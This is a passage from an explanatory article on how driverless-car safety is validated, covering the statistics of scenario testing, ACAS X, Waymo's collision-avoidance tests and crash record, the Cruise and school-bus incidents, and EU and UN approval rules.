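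The other option is to show that c is small. For a total of 2 × 10⁻⁸, c must be below about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the ADS may fail in no more than one in 120,000 unlisted encounters. Showing this by random sampling takes about 360,000 unlisted encounters without a failure. Only 0.12% of encounters are unlisted, so the car would need about 300 million encounters in total to collect them. This is the same number as before, because in both cases the engineers must show that an event's probability is below 10⁻⁸.

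The library cannot supply these encounters, since any type that engineers add to it is no longer unlisted. The closest substitute is a set of held-out types. If the ADS passes 300 scenarios drawn at random from that set, c is below about 1%, provided that the held-out types resemble the unlisted ones. The bound on θ then falls a hundredfold to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 600 times too high.

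*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) finds a similar gap in industry safety standards. Their terminology emphasises risks from hazards that engineers have specifically identified, and it carries over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles. A driverless car has to operate in an open world where nobody has identified every hazard.

### Narrowing the design domain

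A developer can try to reduce m by shrinking the ODD, for example to a few streets in dry weather. This removes some unlisted types and makes the rest of the problem easier to study.

However, m is a share of the encounters inside the ODD, so a narrower ODD can make it larger. Suppose that half of the 10,000 encounters happened on motorways and half in a city, with no types in common, and that two of the 12 types seen once came from the motorways and ten from the city. If a developer restricts the ODD to motorways, the estimated missing mass falls from 0.12% to 2/5,000, or 0.04%. If the developer restricts it to the city, the estimate rises to 10/5,000, or 0.2%. Even the motorway estimate is 40,000 times as high as 10⁻⁸.

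The developer therefore needs new recordings from the narrower ODD, not just the argument that it is simpler. The ADS also has to stay inside that ODD. Rain can start halfway through a journey, and, as Koopman (2024) points out, a driverless car has no human driver to enforce its operating limits. Some surprises also have little to do with the ODD. For example, a mattress can fall off a trailer in dry weather on a well-mapped street.

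### Stopping when something looks unfamiliar

If the ADS can recognise that something is wrong and stop safely, it does not have to understand an unlisted situation. This would reduce c without listing more types.

Let r be the share of unlisted encounters that the detection software misses, a the chance of failure in those encounters, and b the chance of failure when the software does raise an alarm and the car tries to stop. Then

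c = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the software misses 1% of unlisted encounters, the ADS fails in 10% of the missed encounters, and one attempted stop in 1,000 goes wrong. Then c is about 0.002, and m × c is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. That is 500 times lower than if every unlisted encounter ended in failure, but 240 times higher than 10⁻⁸. To reach 10⁻⁸, even if every stop were perfectly safe, the software could miss only about one unlisted encounter in 12,000. Showing this would take about 36,000 unlisted encounters, drawn in realistic proportions, with the software raising an alarm in every one.

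Making the software more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. If it raises one in every 1,000 ordinary encounters, the car will stop for no reason about every 2.8 hours. Each unnecessary stop in a live motorway lane creates a new danger.

Koopman considers knowing when to ask for help a huge technical challenge that is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In the case of the construction worker's stop sign, software that looks for strange objects would find only a person, a pole and a sign, all of them familiar.

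Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants, people who can advise a car when its software cannot determine what to do. Koopman thinks robotaxis cannot currently operate safely without them except in very restricted conditions. But an assistant needs time to understand the scene, potentially tens of seconds or more. That delay may be acceptable when a road is blocked, but not when a mattress lands 30 metres ahead. The company also needs enough assistants for events such as a power cut, which might leave many of its cars needing help at once.

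The failure rates of separate protections can be multiplied only if the protections fail independently. If the ADS fails in 1% of unfamiliar encounters and the detection software misses 1% of them, independence implies that both will fail in one unfamiliar encounter in 10,000. Butler and Finelli examine the same assumption for systems in which three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs, independence implies that two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion.

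They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a camera image with heavy glare may cause errors in both the ADS and the software meant to detect those errors.

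Showing that coincident failures of redundant programs are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which one occurs every ten million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years, see none, and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

### Driving by formal rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed as an alternative to relying on scenario tests, defines safe distances mathematically. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

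v₁t + ½At² + (v₁ + At)² / (2B) − v₂² / (2F),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car behind may accelerate at up to A during its response time t and then brakes at B or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than F.

If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of one second, A at 2 m/s², B at 6 m/s² and F at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 60 metres. The rule covers every speed and manoeuvre within its assumptions, even in scenarios nobody has listed, so it could reduce both u and c. A simple program could also check that the planner always obeys the rule. Koopman calls this arrangement a "doer" and a "checker", and says the doer can use machine learning because the checker, which is conventional software, is entirely responsible for safety.

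The rule depends on accurate information about what is ahead and how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car behind can brake at only 4 m/s², the required gap grows from 60 to 103 metres. A planner that still assumes 6 m/s² may crash even though it follows its rule. If the car in front hits a wall, it stops much faster than F allows. If the perception software does not detect the mattress, the planner cannot apply any distance rule to it. Koopman's slides propose safety checkers for control and planning software, but show only question marks for perception based on machine learning.

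The RSS proof, like the earlier proofs about braking, holds only for its model. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers in other fields add a margin to cover differences between the model and reality, but that software often has no equivalent. Liu and Feng add that the assumptions behind formal driving methods are hard to design and verify because they may vary between scenarios.

A developer who relies on RSS therefore needs evidence about how often its assumptions are false in ways that lead to a crash. To support a total of 10⁻⁸, these violations must be about that rare, so the developer again has to measure rare events. RSS helps most where its assumptions are easy to test separately, as with braking on dry asphalt. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

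### Starting with some confidence

All the large test counts above were calculated as if the assessor had no prior knowledge of the ADS. In practice, engineers know something about how it was designed and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail.

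*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only partial knowledge, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some value. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the final claim.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that θ is at most 10⁻⁸, and begins with confidence φ that θ is at most 10⁻⁹. In the least favourable case, θ is exactly 10⁻⁹ if the assessor is right, and only just above 10⁻⁸ if not, because this makes the two cases as hard as possible to tell apart. After n scenarios without a failure, the confidence that the claim is true is

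φe^(−n/10⁹) / [φe^(−n/10⁹) + (1 − φ)e^(−n/10⁸)].

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives the number of scenarios needed.

| Prior confidence that θ is at most 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

With 95% prior confidence, the assessor would need no tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. The table is consistent with this, and also shows how much of the final confidence would come from the prior. Real fleets crash, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to test records that contain failures.

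Justifying 90% confidence is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has worked on all n previous products. If an assessor starts with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. Here a success means an earlier ADS with a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating that from scratch would take three billion scenarios for each ADS. The earlier products must also be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

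Passing the scenario library does not justify the prior either, because it is evidence about u, while the prior is about θ, which includes the unlisted types. Zhao and colleagues say it remains an open problem to find suitable priors for automated vehicles and translate them into beliefs about the failure probability per scenario.

### Releasing the cars in stages

A developer can also accept that the evidence before release will be incomplete and start with a small service. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have less stringent requirements early in their operational life. With few cars on the road, even a fairly high failure rate causes little total harm, and failure-free driving adds to the evidence for a larger fleet.

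Suppose a service has driven a million miles without a serious crash and plans to continue to ten million. The formula for an assessor with no prior knowledge puts the chance of getting there without one at 1/10. Expanding in small steps does not change this. The chance of reaching two million miles without a serious crash is 1/2, and the chance of then going from two million to ten million without one is 1/5, which multiply to 1/10. Small steps still help because the developer can stop after the first serious crash, when fewer cars with the same defect are on the road.

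For this to work, the company has to detect failures and near misses quickly, investigate them honestly and be willing to halt the expansion. It also has to be wary of repairs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault and make the system arbitrarily worse, so failure-free miles from before the repair are weaker evidence afterwards. Moving to a new city also weakens that evidence. Koopman argues that adding vehicles, miles and cities inevitably exposes a robotaxi service to more rare cases, and that companies should fix each one when they first see it instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story.

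The great advantage of road experience over a library is that it includes the unlisted types. If a fleet completes 300 million randomly occurring ten-second scenarios without a serious failure, θ is below 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence, whatever the values of u, m and c. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this takes about 21 million miles, which the largest robotaxi fleets have far exceeded. Nobody had that evidence when the first driverless cars went into service, and passengers and other road users bear the risk while a company collects it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore consider releasing such a system a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which they say developers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

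## What has happened when validated systems met situations outside their tests?

ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, suits validation by simulation better than most safety systems. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system called TCAS, and the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the next standard in September 2018.

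### Millions of simulated aircraft encounters

Two aircraft in open sky are a much simpler scenario than a city street. ACAS X receives the other aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude as numbers, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. It also chooses from a short list of instructions. The pass criterion is clear because a near collision is defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

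Engineers also know a lot about how often different encounters occur. Researchers fitted a statistical model to many radar recordings from across US airspace. A simulator can draw random encounters from this model, so its results can be used to estimate the failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory studies that compared the two systems on several sets of encounters. The middle row of this table comes from the radar-based model.

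| Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters with TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 |
| 6.0 million | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X did better on every set. Sampling error is also small, since if all encounters counted equally, the set of six million would contain about 1,040 near collisions with ACAS X, giving a standard error of about 3%. But the rate for ACAS X is twice as high in the largest set as in the set of six million, and more than 100 times as high in the smallest. Differences that large must come mainly from the choice of encounters. The simulations are therefore good evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but weaker evidence of how often near collisions will happen in real flight. The mix of encounters will also change, since one reason for replacing TCAS was that the authorities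 expected much heavier air traffic.

While ACAS X was still in development, Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search a prototype for its most likely failures. They took 100 starting positions from the radar-based model and let the algorithm choose how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It found a near collision in 18 of the 100 cases. The algorithm was designed to steer the aircraft towards each other, so this is not a failure rate. In the other 82 cases, either no near collision was possible or the algorithm missed one.

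In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the first pilot took to respond, and that pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. Other failures involved a very fast turn, or a pilot who flew against the instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues considered many of these cases extremely unlikely in practice. Making ACAS X intervene earlier would prevent some of them but cause more unnecessary alerts, so the designers had to balance the two.

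All these failures were unusual combinations of things the simulator modelled. The simulated sensors had no noise and every pilot eventually obeyed the instruction, so the search could not find a failure that began with a wrong altitude reading or a pilot who never obeyed.

Other researchers tried to prove ACAS X safe. Its core is a lookup table with 29,212,664 regions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that verifying the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases, which is too many to check. The researchers instead worked out a "safe region" for each instruction: the positions and speeds from which obeying it avoids a collision. The 2021 paper's model also allows the two pilots to make independent decisions.

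*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem for one of the earlier models. The aircraft never collide if they start in a safe region and the system issues a new instruction only when they are in that instruction's safe region. The theorem covers every encounter in the model, including those that nobody simulated, but it assumes, among other things, that the pilot reacts within a certain time. It also does not show that the real lookup table's instructions always meet the condition, so engineers have to check that separately.

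### How Waymo chose its collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used collision-avoidance tests before it started driverless services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover situations in which another road user does something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the automated driving system has to brake or swerve urgently. They have no equivalent of the radar model, and Waymo did not try to match real-world frequencies.

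Engineers built the library by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, and dropping combinations that could not lead to a conflict. They compared the library with crash databases and recordings of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes. Whenever a test car met a conflict that was missing from the library, they added it.

Waymo based its scenario library for the new cities on the one for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where it already ran a service. Recordings showed that the cars were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passing close and fast were 17 times as common in the new cities. Waymo therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly swerves out of a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a parked delivery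 truck.

For each scenario, Waymo compares the ADS with a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. The simulated driver's response time is based on data from human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops quickly. Engineers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right separately, then count only the best result. This standard is demanding because real drivers are sometimes inattentive and can't try all three manoeuvres. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with this model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

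The ADS passes if it does at least as well as the simulated human in each group of related scenarios. Engineers count both collisions and events with a high predicted risk of serious injury. The ADS can do worse than the human in one scenario if it does enough better in others in the group. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to demand a better result in every variation.

Waymo also concentrates on scenarios of medium difficulty, because a scenario does little to distinguish good driving from bad if the simulated human avoids the collision easily or cannot avoid it at all. This focus makes the tests efficient, but an ADS might fail in a situation that almost any human would handle, for example because it misinterprets its sensor data. Waymo relies on other methods to find such failures, including hazard analysis and simulated replays of ordinary driving.

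To check the simulator, engineers reproduce about 70 of the scenarios on a test track, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, so that the simulation does not exaggerate its braking. Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, report that the simulator gave a conservative count of collisions. They also ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

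These checks are useful, but the totals can match even when the results for individual scenarios differ. The track tests also leave out collisions between cars, which would be too dangerous to stage.

### The crash record since then

The best independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

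| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Ran into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
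| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and only a large error in the researchers' judgements could account for the difference. The injury comparison is less clear, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt when they crashed. There are far too few crashes with cyclists to draw a conclusion, and the same is true of deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

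Waymo told Claims Journal that the findings supported its own analysis, which had found 79% fewer injury crashes over its first 56.7 million driverless miles. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but both analyses use Waymo's mileage figures and cover mostly the same driving. IIHS's president said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results showed the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways, where Waymo's cars did not then drive without a human, and warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

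The record does not show how much simulation contributed. Waymo also drove test cars on public roads for years, analysed hazards, checked its hardware, opened each service in stages and gave its cars remote assistants. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes several scenario-based programmes, of which collision avoidance was one. To isolate the effect of simulation, researchers would need a comparable fleet that skipped only the simulated tests, and nobody would want to deploy one.

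A more practical test would be to compare the crash record with a prediction made in advance. If Waymo had predicted from simulation that its cars would have 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles, the IIHS figure of 1.28 would strongly support the method. But Kusano and colleagues say that the library does not weight scenarios by how often they occur and is not meant to estimate an overall crash rate. It therefore provides no such prediction to compare with the record.

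Crash counts do not show how often the cars avoided a collision by braking or swerving. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and 28 of the cars were standing still. A lower crash rate could reflect better emergency manoeuvres or cautious driving that keeps a car out of emergencies.

### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The car dragged her, which probably injured her further, according to Teoh and colleagues. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and the crash contributed to the end of its robotaxi programme.

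Teoh and colleagues do not say whether Cruise had tested anything similar, so the situation may have been untested, tested badly, or tested and passed. But a developer could easily miss such a situation, because a simulated test that ends at first contact gives the same result whether the ADS would have stopped on the spot or driven on with someone underneath.

Choosing scenarios by how well a human could avoid the collision would not necessarily help engineers test what a car does after one. When someone lands directly in front of a moving car, even an attentive driver may be unable to avoid hitting them. A method like Waymo's would then give the scenario low priority, because the collision does not separate good drivers from bad ones. Their behaviour after the collision does, so engineers need to continue the simulation past that point and set a separate criterion for what the car does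 next.

Crash statistics don't establish how safe Cruise was overall, either. The IIHS researchers counted 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars, but they did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not calculate a comparable crash rate.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, and wait until the signals end. In October 2025, the road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car in Georgia had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student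 was crossing the street (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

Waymo explained the cause in a recall report filed with NHTSA that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo completed a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could set off again while the bus's signals were still active.

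Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, shortly after the company rolled out the release widely. In October, its engineers noticed that these events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. They installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Waymo had written software specifically for school buses, so a stopped school bus was clearly not an unlisted scenario type. The filing does not show whether Waymo had tested the August release with one. If it had, the software may have passed because the test was too short, since an ADS that stops correctly but leaves after 20 seconds will pass any test that ends after ten. Or it may have passed because the test used the wrong criterion. None of the known cases ended in a collision, so a test that counted only collisions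 and likely serious injuries, as Waymo's collision-avoidance tests do, would have passed them all. Tests of the earlier software would not have revealed the fault either, because the feature was harmless until the predictions changed.

Waymo said it installed the new software "following successful validation", so the correction counts as tested and passed, though the filing does not describe the tests. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts.

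More incidents followed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

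This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car stayed stopped until it received a wrong answer. The board had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account. Software tests alone could not have covered the failure, because it depended on how a person 1,000 miles away interpreted the scene. The account does not show whether Waymo had tested the car and its assistants together in this situation.

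On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, also reported the inquiry.

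Citations are an incomplete measure of the problem, however. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, because many were recorded by cameras on the buses and other places have no such cameras. Nobody can calculate a failure rate before or after the correction without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

The IIHS comparison does not cover this problem. Its data end eight months before the August release, and crash statistics do not include a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. An opinion piece on Streetsblog, a transport news site, makes the same point about cars that block emergency crews.

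### Driving into emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a pattern of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) said it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a shortfall in what a system can do even when nothing is broken.

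The letter names no company, gives no number of incidents and does not mention testing, so it does not show whether the developers had left such scenes out of their libraries, tested them badly, or tested them and recorded passes. The answer may well differ by company and by kind of incident. A developer could have thorough tests of an ambulance approaching from behind with its siren on, but none of a street that firefighters have closed with cones and flares.

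Morrison did reject rarity as an excuse in advance, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Any engineer could have listed them, so they would count as reasonably foreseeable under almost any definition. A single car may still rarely meet one. If a car meets a closed-off fire scene once every 100,000 miles, a developer with a small test fleet may record only a handful before release. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would meet about 500 in that time.

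## What do regulators accept scenario tests as proof of?

Regulators in Europe and at the United Nations accept scenario tests as one part of a manufacturer's evidence that an ADS is safe. The manufacturer must also have its safety management audited, show that its simulator is credible, test the system on tracks and roads, and monitor its vehicles in service.

An earlier view of certification gave the tests a larger role. In *Certification of AVs*, Balcombe (2020) explained that regulators could not feasibly write a track test for every ADS in every ODD, so they would have to assess most driving in simulation. He then made the familiar inference that "[w]ith sufficient coverage it can be expected that the system would react effectively". Later rules also require coverage but give it much less weight.

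### The European Union's minimum scenarios

In the EU, a national authority must approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle type before that type goes on sale. The rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) apply to vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a predefined route, and to cars that park themselves.

The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic, pedestrians stepping into the road, and motorway entries and exits. For cut-ins, it fixes which collisions the ADS must avoid. The measure is the time to collision at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. The ADS must avoid a collision if that time is longer than

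v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β is the ADS's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it takes to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. For most vehicles, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. A shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers may brake at only 2.4 m/s², so it has to avoid fewer collisions. Multiplying each time by the closing speed gives the gap.

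| Closing speed | Limit for most vehicles | Limit with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4.0 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13.1 m) | 2.47 s (27.5 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit for most vehicles is 10.8 metres. The ADS is therefore legally required to avoid the collision at 15, 17 and 20 metres, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Although this requirement covers every value in the range, the evidence comes from particular values. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents through "targeted spot checks and tests", and an ADS that fails to detect the other car only at 17 metres could pass all of them.

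The limits also apply in all weather. On a wet road where worn tyres allow a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the ADS would need 15 metres instead of 10.8, so it would have to drive more slowly to keep closing speeds down. A manufacturer can use parameters other than those listed, but it must document its assumptions, show that they leave no unreasonable risk, and support them with monitoring data from vehicles in service.

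### Scenarios that the regulation does not list

The manufacturer must generate further scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in its ODD, and explain its method to the authority. It can derive them from expert analysis, recorded data, or both. For critical scenarios, the regulation advises against limiting parameters to values already found in databases. This is more demanding than using the range that holds 99% of recorded cut-ins, but the regulation does not specify how far beyond the data to go.

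The EU requires an ADS to respond to lost cargo, including when it appears suddenly. In the regulation's table of example events, the debris row covers only an object lying still in the lane, though the next row, for objects such as shopping trolleys, includes movement into the lane. An engineer who worked from the debris row alone would test a mattress lying on the road and miss one sliding off a trailer.

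The regulation also covers what happens after a crash. The ADS must aim to stop the vehicle, and it may not resume normal driving until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. A simulation can test this only if it continues past first contact, as the Cruise crash suggested.

### What an EU approval establishes

Once the authority is satisfied with the documents and the audit, the remaining risk "is deemed to be acceptable for the entry into service" of the vehicle type. "Deemed" means that the law treats the risk as acceptable, even if no one has measured it. The manufacturer remains responsible for the ADS's safety throughout the system's life.

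The manufacturer also has to set its own acceptance criteria for residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all testing and repair. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's driverless total through June 2026. In simulation, it would take about 11 billion ten-second scenarios drawn at random from the operational distribution, and the simulator would have to reproduce every crash that would be fatal in reality.

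No manufacturer could produce that evidence before its first sale, and the regulation doesn't demand it. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. In practice, the authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's reasoning is good enough.

### Fixed tests for a car park

The EU has moved back towards fixed tests for one narrow use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds 17 basic tests for this use. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for additional scenarios from the ODD. The cut-in limits above don't apply, because the car must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path.

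Some tests check for problems that counting collisions in easy scenarios would miss. Testers cover a sensor while the car is moving, cut the car's wireless connection, and put objects with weak contrast or awkward reflections at random points in its path. They also place the "smallest relevant object" in several positions, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp.

However, the manufacturer specifies that object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If a manufacturer chose a dummy the size of a standing child, the tests might not show how the system responds to a crawling one. The duty to avoid all collisions would still apply to the crawling child, so an alert authority would have good reason to request another test.

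Since 2022, the EU had allowed up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. Alongside the new requirements, the Commission now considers it appropriate to lift that limit for valet parking, starting there because suitable systems are ready for large-scale production. A short list of tests is also most informative for valet parking because, unlike with a robotaxi on a motorway, speeds are low, the site is known, and the car can usually stop without creating a new danger.

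### The United Nations framework

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

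In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation No. 185 a draft and gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier date, reporting in June that the framework would probably enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation has no force in a country until that country puts some or all of it into national law.

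The two texts require much the same evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global version requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after release. UN News adds that auditors must check the management system and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

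Regulators accept scenario tests as evidence supporting the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis and check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The authority therefore examines how the manufacturer chose its scenarios as well as whether the ADS passed them. The French transport ministry had proposed using its own list of scenarios to find gaps in a manufacturer's analysis.

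Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, told the World Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also record support from Canada, China, the EU, the UK and the US. OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, was also satisfied, partly because countries with different certification systems now share one approach.

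There are good reasons for this preference. A published set of tests encourages manufacturers to tune their cars to it, and a list written for motorways is of little use for a shuttle on a hospital campus. But a safety case leaves the difficult decisions to the assessor. Two authorities could disagree about whether the same scenario library is sufficient, and the manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one.

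The drafters acknowledge that the rules also have limits, and GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions do not address. This omission matters because remote assistants can make mistakes, as one did when answering a question about a school bus in Austin. The older EU regulation covers remote assistance, at least in outline. If an ADS depends on remote capabilities, the manufacturer's scenarios must include failures of those capabilities.

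Even the definition of "other road users" was open to negotiation. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to it. Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether including animals would require an ADS to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

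### What counts as enough coverage?

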